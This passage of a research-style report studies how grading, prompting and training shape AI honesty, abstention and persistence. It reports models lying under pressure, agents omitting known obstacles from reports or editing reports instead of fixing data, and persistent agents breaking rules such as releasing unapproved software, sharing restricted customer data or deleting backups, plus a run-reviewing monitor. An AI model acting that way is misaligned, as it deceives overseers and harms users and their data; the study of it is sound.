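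Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed the idea further in *Nature*. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they call such questions "open rubric" questions and usually present the rule as a reward for abstaining, which they find easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model that is 60% sure again does better to abstain. They concede that real users rarely state a threshold. A model that abstains well when told the penalty for an error may still misjudge how much an error would matter to a tenant who hasn't said.

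### The same model under different scores

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks slightly higher by accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors.

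These are different models, so the comparison can't separate what they know from how readily they guess. The 2026 paper comes closer to separating the two by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini each twice on the same questions, once without mentioning the grading and once with an instruction to always make a best guess. The last three columns below show the results scored under different penalties.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
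|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, grading not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 21.8 | −54.9 | −208.3 |
| o4-mini, grading not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20.2 | −59.1 | −217.7 |

GPT-5-mini had the same weights, and so the same knowledge, under both instructions. The instruction to guess raised its score by 5.8 points per hundred questions under ordinary grading, but lowered it by 50 points when 1 point was deducted for each wrong answer. A developer who trained a model to abstain instead of guessing would therefore report a loss of capability under ordinary grading and a large gain with the penalty.

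If capability means what a model can do when it tries, the results under the instruction to guess are the fairer measure of factual knowledge, and there GPT-5-mini comes out slightly ahead. Its lower accuracy without that instruction was a matter of disposition. But the penalised scores measure something users care about too, and on those the disposition counts for far more than the small difference in knowledge. (None of the four rows does well with a penalty. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat them all.)

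Telling a model the penalty can change its behaviour. In February 2026 the same researchers tested four leading models of the time on SimpleQA. When the prompt stated the penalty rule, Grok 4's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14, and Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four still scored below zero with the rule in the prompt, so they remained overconfident.

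The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered accuracy in all four models, including from 0.49 to 0.42 in GPT-5, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject the method. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores as well.

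Some newer benchmarks include a penalty for wrong answers in their main score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to leading models and scored them from −100 to 100, where 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score at launch, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. A model can raise its score by learning more facts or by declining more of the questions it would get wrong, so we can't tell from a higher score alone which of the two happened.

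### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

To separate honesty from knowledge, an evaluator needs to find out what a model believes as well as what it states. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with about 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the American poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for example by asking for a press statement that the fact would weaken. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief.

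The benchmark then compares the model's belief with the truth to measure accuracy, and with what the model says under pressure to detect lies. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, even if the belief is false. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 9% and states 9% under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

The researchers tested 30 models, and no model whose results they report was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among ten prominent models, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. When the researchers later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier reply had been truthful, its answer matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases, so in most of these cases it could identify its own false statement.

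Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation with honesty may come from the scoring. The benchmark never counts a model as lying if it has no consistent belief, and smaller models give less consistent neutral answers, so they have fewer chances to be counted as lying. Even so, the results provide no evidence that greater knowledge makes models more honest.

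Honesty scores also rose under two interventions that gave the models no new facts. Adding a one-sentence request for honest and truthful replies to the prompt raised the score of Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, by 12.2%, and that of the larger Llama-2-13B by 8.8%. Training small add-ons to shift each model's internal states towards those it has when prompted to be honest raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%, respectively.

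MASK is only indirect evidence about whether models are honest about uncertainty. It tests whether models under pressure make statements that contradict their beliefs, but a model that bluffs about someone's birthday may have no settled belief to contradict. It also doesn't test for omissions, which matter more when an agent reports on its own work.

### Reasoning training and abstention

A model that thinks longer might notice more often that it can't answer. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than the ordinary models gpt-4o-mini and gpt-4o, and suggested that the reasoning models might be using their reasoning to recognise gaps in their knowledge.

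A broader test the following year, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite. It gave 20 models questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had no known answer, and others left out necessary details, rested on a false premise, or depended on outdated information. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training covers. Making models larger helped little.

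Training incentives probably explain this. Problems used in reasoning training usually have a checkable answer, so a model loses nothing by always giving one. The question "A train leaves at 9:00 and travels 120 km; when does it arrive?" can't be answered without the train's speed, but that training would not have rewarded the model for asking for it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. This suggests that part of the decline that Kirichenko and colleagues measured is a change in what models report, which developers could reverse without making the models any better at mathematics.

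### When agents leave out obstacles

An agent that reports on its own work faces a similar choice. Suppose an agent moving the payroll program finds the file with holiday pay missing, fills the holiday pay column with zeros, and writes that the move is complete. It doesn't need to know anything more to report the missing file, because it already noticed the problem and worked around it.

OpenAI reported this kind of omission in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the two models it released in November 2026. According to their system card (the safety report published with a release), both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The word "known" implies that the models had the information and did not pass it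 on.

A model can get better at its work without reporting on it more fully. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, but was more likely to leave obstacles out of its reports.

Whether a fuller report makes an agent more capable again depends on how capability is scored. A benchmark that runs the agent alone and checks the finished payroll will fail the agent with or without the warning. But a payroll clerk who reads the warning can supply the file in two minutes and get a correct payroll the same day. Such reporting also matters to OpenAI, which held back an intermediate model from its planned October launch partly because the model didn't accurately disclose which actions it had and hadn't taken, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra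 release over safety concerns* (2026).

### The objection from self-knowledge

A sceptic can object that abstaining well is a capability. To decline the right questions, a model has to predict which answers it is likely to get wrong, and it does this less successfully as the questions get harder to judge. On this view, a model that becomes more honest about uncertainty must have learned more about the limits of its knowledge.

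The objection is right that this ability matters. Models A and B in the calibration example each got 70 of 100 questions right, but A was 70% sure of every answer, while B, once relabelled, was 90% sure of half its answers and 50% sure of the rest. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so A should abstain on every question and score 0. B answers only the half it is 90% sure of, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and scores 45 − 15 = 30. Both models know the same number of answers, so the whole difference comes from B's ability to tell which of its answers are more likely to be right.

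But a model may have this ability without using it. Without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every hundred, but only about 6 more correctly. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined. It had therefore been good at choosing which questions to decline, and it had that ability whether or not it was told to guess.

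OpenAI's post answers the objection differently, arguing that knowing one's limits can be easier than knowing the answer, and that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In its example, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer. But the example also supports the objection, because most questions people ask a good model resemble the second case.

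A developer can therefore test whether training made the model better at choosing which questions to decline or only more willing to decline them. The old model's confidence can be measured from its probabilities or from how often its repeated answers agree. If low confidence already marked the questions that the new model declines, training changed a habit. If the new model declines questions it would have gotten wrong and that neither measure had flagged, it has gained a capability, even if it knows no more birthdays than before.

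### From explanation to improvement

Explaining why models bluff has not by itself made any of them more honest or more accurate. The theorem about base models predicts which facts they will get wrong, but it doesn't help them learn those facts. The argument about grading didn't affect scores until the researchers wrote the penalty into a prompt. The consistency check they added resembles methods other teams had already used.

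Training can build the same incentive into the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning on checkable questions. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.3, for example, the model scores best on average by abstaining whenever it is less than 30% sure. Across several models and datasets, changing the size of the abstention reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

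Plain accuracy rose most when the prompt told a cautious model to guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 37% to 46%, although the instruction gave neither model new information. Extra computation produced a smaller gain. When errors carried no penalty, Kalai and colleagues had each of their four models choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which raised accuracy by a further one or two percentage points. A developer could have taken either step without a theory of why models hallucinate.

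## When does persistence help an agent, and when does it do harm?

Persistence helps an agent that has the skills to finish a job and some way of checking its progress. Such an agent may be wrong to stop early, even if it honestly reports that the job is unfinished. Persistence does harm when further work could damage what is already done, or when the agent can finish only by breaking a rule. Training can make an agent more or less persistent, and one attempt to explain how has already produced a stronger agent.

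### Stopping early

Agents often give up on long tasks before anything forces them to. In the simulated businesses that Liu and colleagues built, the agent had used up its tool calls in only 169 (6%) of the 2,826 failed runs. When an agent submitted a final answer, the system asked whether it was sure it wanted to end the entire task, and the agent had to submit the answer again to confirm.

The models differed far more on long tasks than on short ones. Grok 4.6 met 95.5% of the goals in the shortest tasks and 73.4% in the longest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 92.3% to 21.3%. Gemini evidently had most of the separate skills, so its low score on the longest tasks came from their length or from how their parts depended on one another. These scores alone can't show whether it stopped too soon or made more mistakes.

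Continuing helped some agents. Among runs that had met a failure, extra tool calls raised the share that completed the whole task from 5.3% to 27.4%, so about one in five succeeded only because the agent kept going. The extra calls made little difference to the average share of goals met on the longest tasks.

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that had to keep exploring with agents that could stop when they liked. Each agent had to work out the hidden rules of a simulated world, such as how alien organisms with three copies of every gene inherit traits. When allowed to stop, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics laboratory from 71 to 12, and its score rose slightly. Qwen3-235B cut its calls from 99 to 25 in a world of letter sequences, and its score fell by 6.4 points. Stopping early can therefore be a mistake or a sensible way to avoid unnecessary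 work.

Forcing agents to explore for longer didn't reliably help either. The researchers gave another model, GLM-4.5, between 25 and 150 steps. In a grid world, its score peaked at 125 steps and then fell. In the genetics laboratory, it did best with 25 steps, the fewest they tried.

### Losing track of the task

An agent can also keep working and fail because it has lost track of the task. Luo and colleagues saw agents settle on an early assumption and then explore only within it. Telling such an agent to continue produces more of the same work. GLM-4.5 did better when the researchers cleared the conversation as it neared the model's limit and had the agent reread the notes it had kept.

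Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, studied more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length by the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so failed attempts did not add to the length. As tasks got longer, planning errors and forgetting came to dominate the failures. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, and persistence could not have recovered what was lost.

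Persistence can partly make up for forgetting. When a conversation gets too long, the system that Liu and colleagues used replaces the older part with a summary, and details may drop out. When an agent needed an earlier result, its first attempt to use it passed the checks 84.5% of the time if the result was still in view and 77.2% if it had dropped out. Further attempts raised these rates to 91.8% and 89.8%, but agents that had lost the result needed about twice as many extra checks.

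Telling an agent to continue, as with the payroll job, can help distinguish the two problems. If the agent finishes only after someone also restates the goal and lists the completed steps, it had probably lost track of the task.

### What METR's task lengths capture

The best-known measure of how agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a job that takes an expert five hours counts as a five-hour task even if the agent finishes it in ten minutes.

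Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. Researchers time people on the tasks, and each model attempts each task about eight times. They then fit a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and a sets how steeply the success rate falls as t grows. This is the ordinary capability curve from earlier, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon as the ability. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because σ(x) reaches 0.8 only at x = 1.39. If a were 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 2.3 doublings below h, so a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

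A time horizon measures capability in the sense used here, but like other benchmark scores, it reflects both skill and persistence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use.

Adapting to mistakes matters so much because small error rates compound. Suppose the payroll job takes 300 steps, each step goes wrong 2% of the time, and the agent repairs a share r of its mistakes. It then finishes with probability

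(1 − 0.02 × (1 − r))^300

An agent that repairs none of its mistakes has a 0.2% chance of completing the task. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance is 55%, and if it repairs 99%, the chance is 94%. The agent makes mistakes equally often in all three cases. But repairing a mistake takes skill as well as the inclination to try, so growth in the length of tasks that models can complete doesn't show how much more persistent they have become.

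The horizon has grown quickly. The 2025 paper put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In May 2026, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported roughly 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper edge of what METR could measure.

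These recent figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks left that the best models fail. METR (2026) acknowledged this in January, after enlarging its set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

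Multiplying the human time a task takes by ten may not always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

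The tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much real work, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are far shorter. Self-contained tasks probably also favour persistence, because an agent working on one can do little damage to other people's work.

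### Asking an agent to keep going

The easiest way to make an agent more persistent is to tell it to keep going. In 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommended reminding agents to keep going until they have completely resolved the user's request, to look things up with their tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call and reflect on the result. Together, these three reminders raised GPT-4.1's score on an internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by close to 20%.

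The guide doesn't report the effect of the persistence reminder alone, but it does say that getting the model to plan explicitly raised the pass rate by 4%. If the effects add up, which they may not, most of the gain came from the other two reminders. It is also unclear whether "20%" means percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, came closer to isolating persistence. They told the agent not to stop until the work was fully done, and sent it up to six reminders to continue if it tried to stop. On ten hard optimisation problems, three open-weight models submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs with this prompting and 60.0% without it. The models also made two and a half times as many tool calls when prompted this way.

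Most of the improvement came from the reminders. On a scale of solution quality, the agents averaged 0.628 without the prompting, 0.650 with only the opening line, and 0.780 after six reminders. Nearly all of the gain came by the fourth reminder. The researchers attribute the extra valid solutions to more checking rather than a better search for answers. Since the weights never changed, the prompting must have elicited an ability the models already had.

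Encouragement that brings a weaker model closer to the right amount of persistence can make a stronger one persist too much. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* has one set of prompts for making the model more eager to continue and another for making it less so. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had been telling models to be thorough when they gathered information. This worked well with older models, but it made GPT-5 search repeatedly on small tasks when it already knew enough. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 made better decisions about when to search.

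The same guide advises developers to say when an agent should stop, and to let it search freely but make it much readier to consult the user before it deletes a file. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the chance that another hour of work finishes the job, V the value of finishing, c the cost of the hour, q the chance that the agent breaks something, and D the damage if it does. Continuing is worthwhile when

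p × V > c + q × D

Suppose finishing the payroll move is worth 100, the chance of finishing in the next hour is 10%, and the hour costs 2. If the agent is only reading error messages, it has no chance of doing damage, and it should continue because the expected gain of 10 is more than the cost of 2. If it is rewriting employees' records, with a 2% chance of doing damage worth 500, the expected cost rises to 12 and it should stop and ask. An instruction never to stop ignores both the cost of the hour and the risk of damage.

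To follow this rule, an agent would need a good estimate of p, which current agents often lack. Li and colleagues found that an agent's confidence halfway through a research task predicts success little better than chance.

### How demonstrations set the trait

Training can change how persistent a model is even when nobody mentions persistence. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, the researchers varied how much of each demonstration a model saw. They started with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and about 59,000 records of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completing jobs by typing commands. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict what the stronger model did next.

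They trained four versions on the same records, which they cut off after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The shortest records showed how jobs begin but rarely included what the stronger model did after its second or third attempt failed. Each version made eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. The table gives averages over four rounds of testing, except for the last two columns, which split the successes by whether the agent met an error message.

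| Cut-off (tokens) | Hours of training | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Successes without an error | Successes after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 10.2 | 78 | 24 | 17 | 61 |
| 8K | 21.7 | 97 | 25 | 25 | 72 |
| 12K | 35.4 | 111 | 29 | 29 | 82 |
| 16K | 50.8 | 110 | 26 | 27 | 83 |

Up to 12K, longer demonstrations produced agents that succeeded more often. Some of this improvement came from persistence. In one task, agents had to build an old Fortran program. The first build always fails, so an agent can succeed only by repairing it. The 4K version succeeded in two of eight attempts and the 16K version in seven. In another task, recovering an archive's password, successful agents needed about 30 rounds of trial and adjustment. The 4K and 8K versions never solved it, while the 12K version succeeded four times and the 16K version five.

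The 4K version persisted too little in the logs of a task to fix a program that collects data from a website. Once it had seen the fault, it never recovered. In some runs it decided the faulty output was acceptable, and in others it edited the report instead of correcting the data behind it. Four of the 16K version's five successes on this task came after the fault had appeared, one after 22 rounds.

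The longer demonstrations must have taught the model more than persistence, because successes without any error rose from 17 to 29 between 4K and 12K, proportionally more than successes after an error. These demonstrations also gave the model more than three times as many hours of training, so the experiment varied the amount of training along with its content.

The 12K and 16K versions had almost the same total number of successes, but distributed differently across tasks. Of the 34 tasks that at least one of the four versions solved, the 16K version did better than the 12K version on 11 and worse on 13. The gains came mostly on tasks that require a long recovery. Successful runs also got longer, from an average of 10.8 rounds to 12.7. On some tasks that agents with shorter training had handled well, the 16K version kept correcting work that was already good enough. For example, it broke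 working scripts while trying to fix trivial flaws. With only eight attempts per task, a change of one or two successes on a single task means little, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any one example.

### The argument about bias and complexity

The researchers attribute the levelling off to two opposing kinds of error. The first, which they call temporal supervision bias, comes from what the cut leaves out. Two agents might imitate the stronger model equally well for the first 4,000 tokens and then behave quite differently, because their training contained nothing about what comes next. This bias shrinks as the cut moves later.

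The second kind of error comes from having a limited number of demonstrations. Most jobs begin much the same way, with the agent listing files and reading instructions. Later, each job has its own history of errors and repairs, so the same number of demonstrations has to cover far more varied situations. This error grows as the cut moves later. If it eventually grows faster than the first error shrinks, the best cut lies somewhere in the middle.

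The theorem puts an upper limit on the two errors combined. For a given cut, the part due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes about four times as many. In line with the argument, the trained models predicted the later parts of demonstrations less well, even where their training had covered them.

However, an upper limit on the error that is lowest in the middle doesn't prove that the true error is lowest there. The theorem also concerns how well an agent imitates the stronger model in situations the stronger model got into, while a working agent gets into situations of its own. The researchers say the theorem doesn't explain why the 16K version persisted too much, and they treat that as an observation that still needs a theory.

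### From the explanation to a stronger agent

If the later parts of demonstrations are useful but hard to learn, a model might do better by learning the early parts first and then only the later parts it is ready for. The researchers based a new training method on this idea. They first trained a model on all the demonstrations, cut at 8K. They then used this model to calculate how probable the next stretch of each longer demonstration was, kept the most probable 75%, and continued training on those up to 16K.

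The resulting agent succeeded in 126 attempts, compared with 110 after ordinary training at 16K. The number of tasks it solved in at least six of eight attempts rose from 9 to 14. Successes also rose from 64 to 73 on a newer version of Terminal-Bench and from 137 to 155 on a third set of tasks. A version that kept only half of the longer demonstrations succeeded in 122 attempts on the first set and took 23% less training time than ordinary training.

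This study is a clear case of research that went from explaining how a trait forms to improving performance. It is capability work by the definition used here, and its stated aim is to make agents more reliable and efficient. A safety researcher who had run the first half of the study just to learn why agents give up would have had the same evidence for the new method.

But the explanation doesn't account for the whole gain. Training in two stages while keeping all the longer demonstrations gave 123 successes, and keeping a random 75% gave 122. Most of the improvement from 110 to 126 therefore came from training in stages, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the last few successes are close to the normal variation between tests. Selection made a larger difference when the second stage went only to 12K and kept a quarter of the data. The most probable quarter gave 125 successes, a random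 quarter 116, and the least probable quarter 108.

The theory's prediction that a model should need more demonstrations as the cut moves later, if their later parts are more varied, did hold up. Increasing the random sample from 25% to 75% raised successes from 111 to 122 with the cut at 16K, but only from 116 to 118 with the cut at 12K.

The method did not fix excessive persistence either. On the text-editor task where the 16K version had done worse than the 8K version, selection cut the 16K version's successes from three in eight to one in eight. On the Fortran task, the agent still succeeded seven times when it learned from the most probable 75% of the demonstrations, but only once when it learned from the least probable 75%. The choice of demonstrations can therefore greatly affect how often an agent recovers on a particular task, which is useful to know for anyone who wants to strengthen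 or weaken the trait.

### Tasks that no agent can finish within the rules

Persistence does a different kind of harm when a task has no acceptable solution. Lee and colleagues wrote three such tasks and used the same kind of prompting that had helped with the optimisation problems. In one, the agent has to shrink a store of records below a size limit. Deleting everything the rules allow still leaves the store too large, and the remaining records are under a legal hold. In another, the agent has to release software that a manager hasn't approved. In the third, it has to send a partner a list of customers, including some whose data the privacy policy doesn't allow it to share. In every task, the agent could stop, report the conflict and leave everything intact.

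Four models ran 48 times under each of six conditions. In two conditions the agent worked alone, one with the persistence prompting and one without. In the other four it had the prompting and also heard from a simulated user each time it finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The table shows how often the agent broke a rule, based on automatic checks of the final files and records.

| Condition | Three open models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
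|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the persistence prompting | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| Alone, with it | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| User who doesn't respond | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| User who says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| User who says "I trust you" | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| User who asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Across all four models, the prompting doubled the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% (p < 0.001). The rate rose in every model, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which had broken no rules without the prompting.

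The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why, before letting it continue. With this user, the open models broke rules about as often as they had without the prompting, even though the questions gave no hint about safety. One plausible reason is that an agent asked to justify a step has to look again at the rules that apply to it. The questions did not lower scores on the optimisation problems, where agents scored 76.5 with a questioning user and an average of 76.0 with the other three.

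But the user's questions may explain less of the drop than the comparison suggests. The open models' rate of rule-breaking fell from 68.8% to 47.2% with an unresponsive user, whose every turn was just a note that there was no response. All four conditions with a user also included a pause in which the agent had to seek approval before its first change to a file or database. The interruptions or the pause may account for much of the drop. One open model broke rules slightly less often with the unresponsive user than with the questioning one, though the difference was a single run. The clearest evidence that the user's words mattered is the gap between questions (41.7%) and expressions of trust (65.3%).

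The researchers also tried to get some of the benefit of a questioning user without one. They told agents to keep a file noting what they were doing, why, and what each decision relied on. In the three models they tested, this cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, while a questioning user cut them to 25.0%. GPT-5.6 Luna improved as much with the notes as with the user. gpt-oss-20b wrote its notes in every run but still broke rules exactly as often as before.

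The study used a narrow sample of three business operations tasks, and only one of the models was a closed commercial system. The users were fixed scripts. Because no task had a legitimate solution, the percentages don't measure how often persistent agents break rules in ordinary work, where most tasks do have one. The software that ran the agents also had its own instruction to keep working until the task was complete, which the researchers left in place, so even the lowest rates come from agents under some pressure to finish.

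The prompting may also have changed a trait other than persistence. An agent that correctly stopped and reported the conflict got another message, up to six times, telling it to reread the request and keep going. It might reasonably have taken this as an order to put the request above the rule. If so, some of the violations came from following instructions too closely, and an agent that persisted out of habit might behave differently. Lee and colleagues note that developers can also instil persistence through training, and they don't claim that prompted and trained persistence are the same.

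### Remembering the limits of a long task

OpenAI's July 2026 post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and became persistent through training. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. During limited internal use, it took unwanted actions that OpenAI had not anticipated in its existing tests, and the company paused access to it.

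OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and after several weeks it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

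OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions, because it had found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer. The resulting model "remained aligned through longer rollouts", meaning that it kept to what the user wanted for more of a long run. OpenAI gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

This result makes safety work hard to separate from capability work. Remembering an instruction after several hours of work is a capability, since success falls as the run gets longer, and OpenAI calls it one. Strengthening it made the model safer, and probably more useful too, because forgetting is one of the main reasons agents fail long tasks. A developer who only wanted agents to finish more tasks would have had good reason to do the same training.

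Better memory would not solve every problem with persistence. Lee and colleagues tested agents with the same memory, and those prompted to persist broke far more rules than those that weren't. They needed a reason to stop when the only way to finish was to break a rule.

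## Do habits such as checking and backtracking create ability or release it?

An agent that reads an error message and tries another fix is getting past an obstacle in its environment. Reasoning models do much the same within their own text when they check a result, find a mistake and go back and try something else. Reinforcement learning on maths and programming tends to make these habits more common, and it also raises scores. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates ability or releases ability the base model already had but seldom used.

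On the release view, base models already have the abilities, so research on how post-training forms dispositions would not count as capability work. The evidence that light tuning is enough for simple instruction following fits this argument well.

The argument that training only releases existing ability does not exempt all research on these habits from being capability work. Reinforcement learning often mostly releases existing ability, but on some long tasks it lets models solve problems they almost never solved before. A model's habits can also determine how much it gains from later training.

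### Success over many attempts

The usual evidence in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model is right with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If training makes it right 95% of the time, its chance of succeeding on a single attempt (pass@1) rises by 90 percentage points, while its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 (pass@100) rises by less than one. The training makes the model much more useful but hardly changes which problems it can solve within 100 attempts. A company moving its payroll program could have the model write 100 versions before this training and run tests to find the five or so that work. But a tenant who asks that same model 100 times how long a landlord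 has to return a deposit gets about five right answers and has no way to tell which they are.

Training can raise a model's score while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve. Suppose a base model is right 5% of the time on half of the problems in a test and 1% of the time on the other half. After training, it is right 90% of the time on the first half and never on the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
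|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 45% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 100 | 81% | 50% |

At high values of k, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME maths competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,000 attempts. Programming problems are more reliable evidence, because code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

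### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

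Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to school maths problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one attempt. It also gave fairly high probability to the reasoning that the trained model wrote. The researchers concluded that training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but often narrowed the range of problems they could solve. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

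Some later studies found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the gap between trained and untrained models on factual questions narrowed as attempts approached 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem test.

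Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, gives a mathematical reason for the trade-off. Liu treats a model as choosing among several strategies, with probabilities that add up to 1. Training moves probability towards the strategies that succeed most often overall. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy can, any such shift makes some problem harder to solve. If the hardest problems depend on strategies that succeed less often than average, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one.

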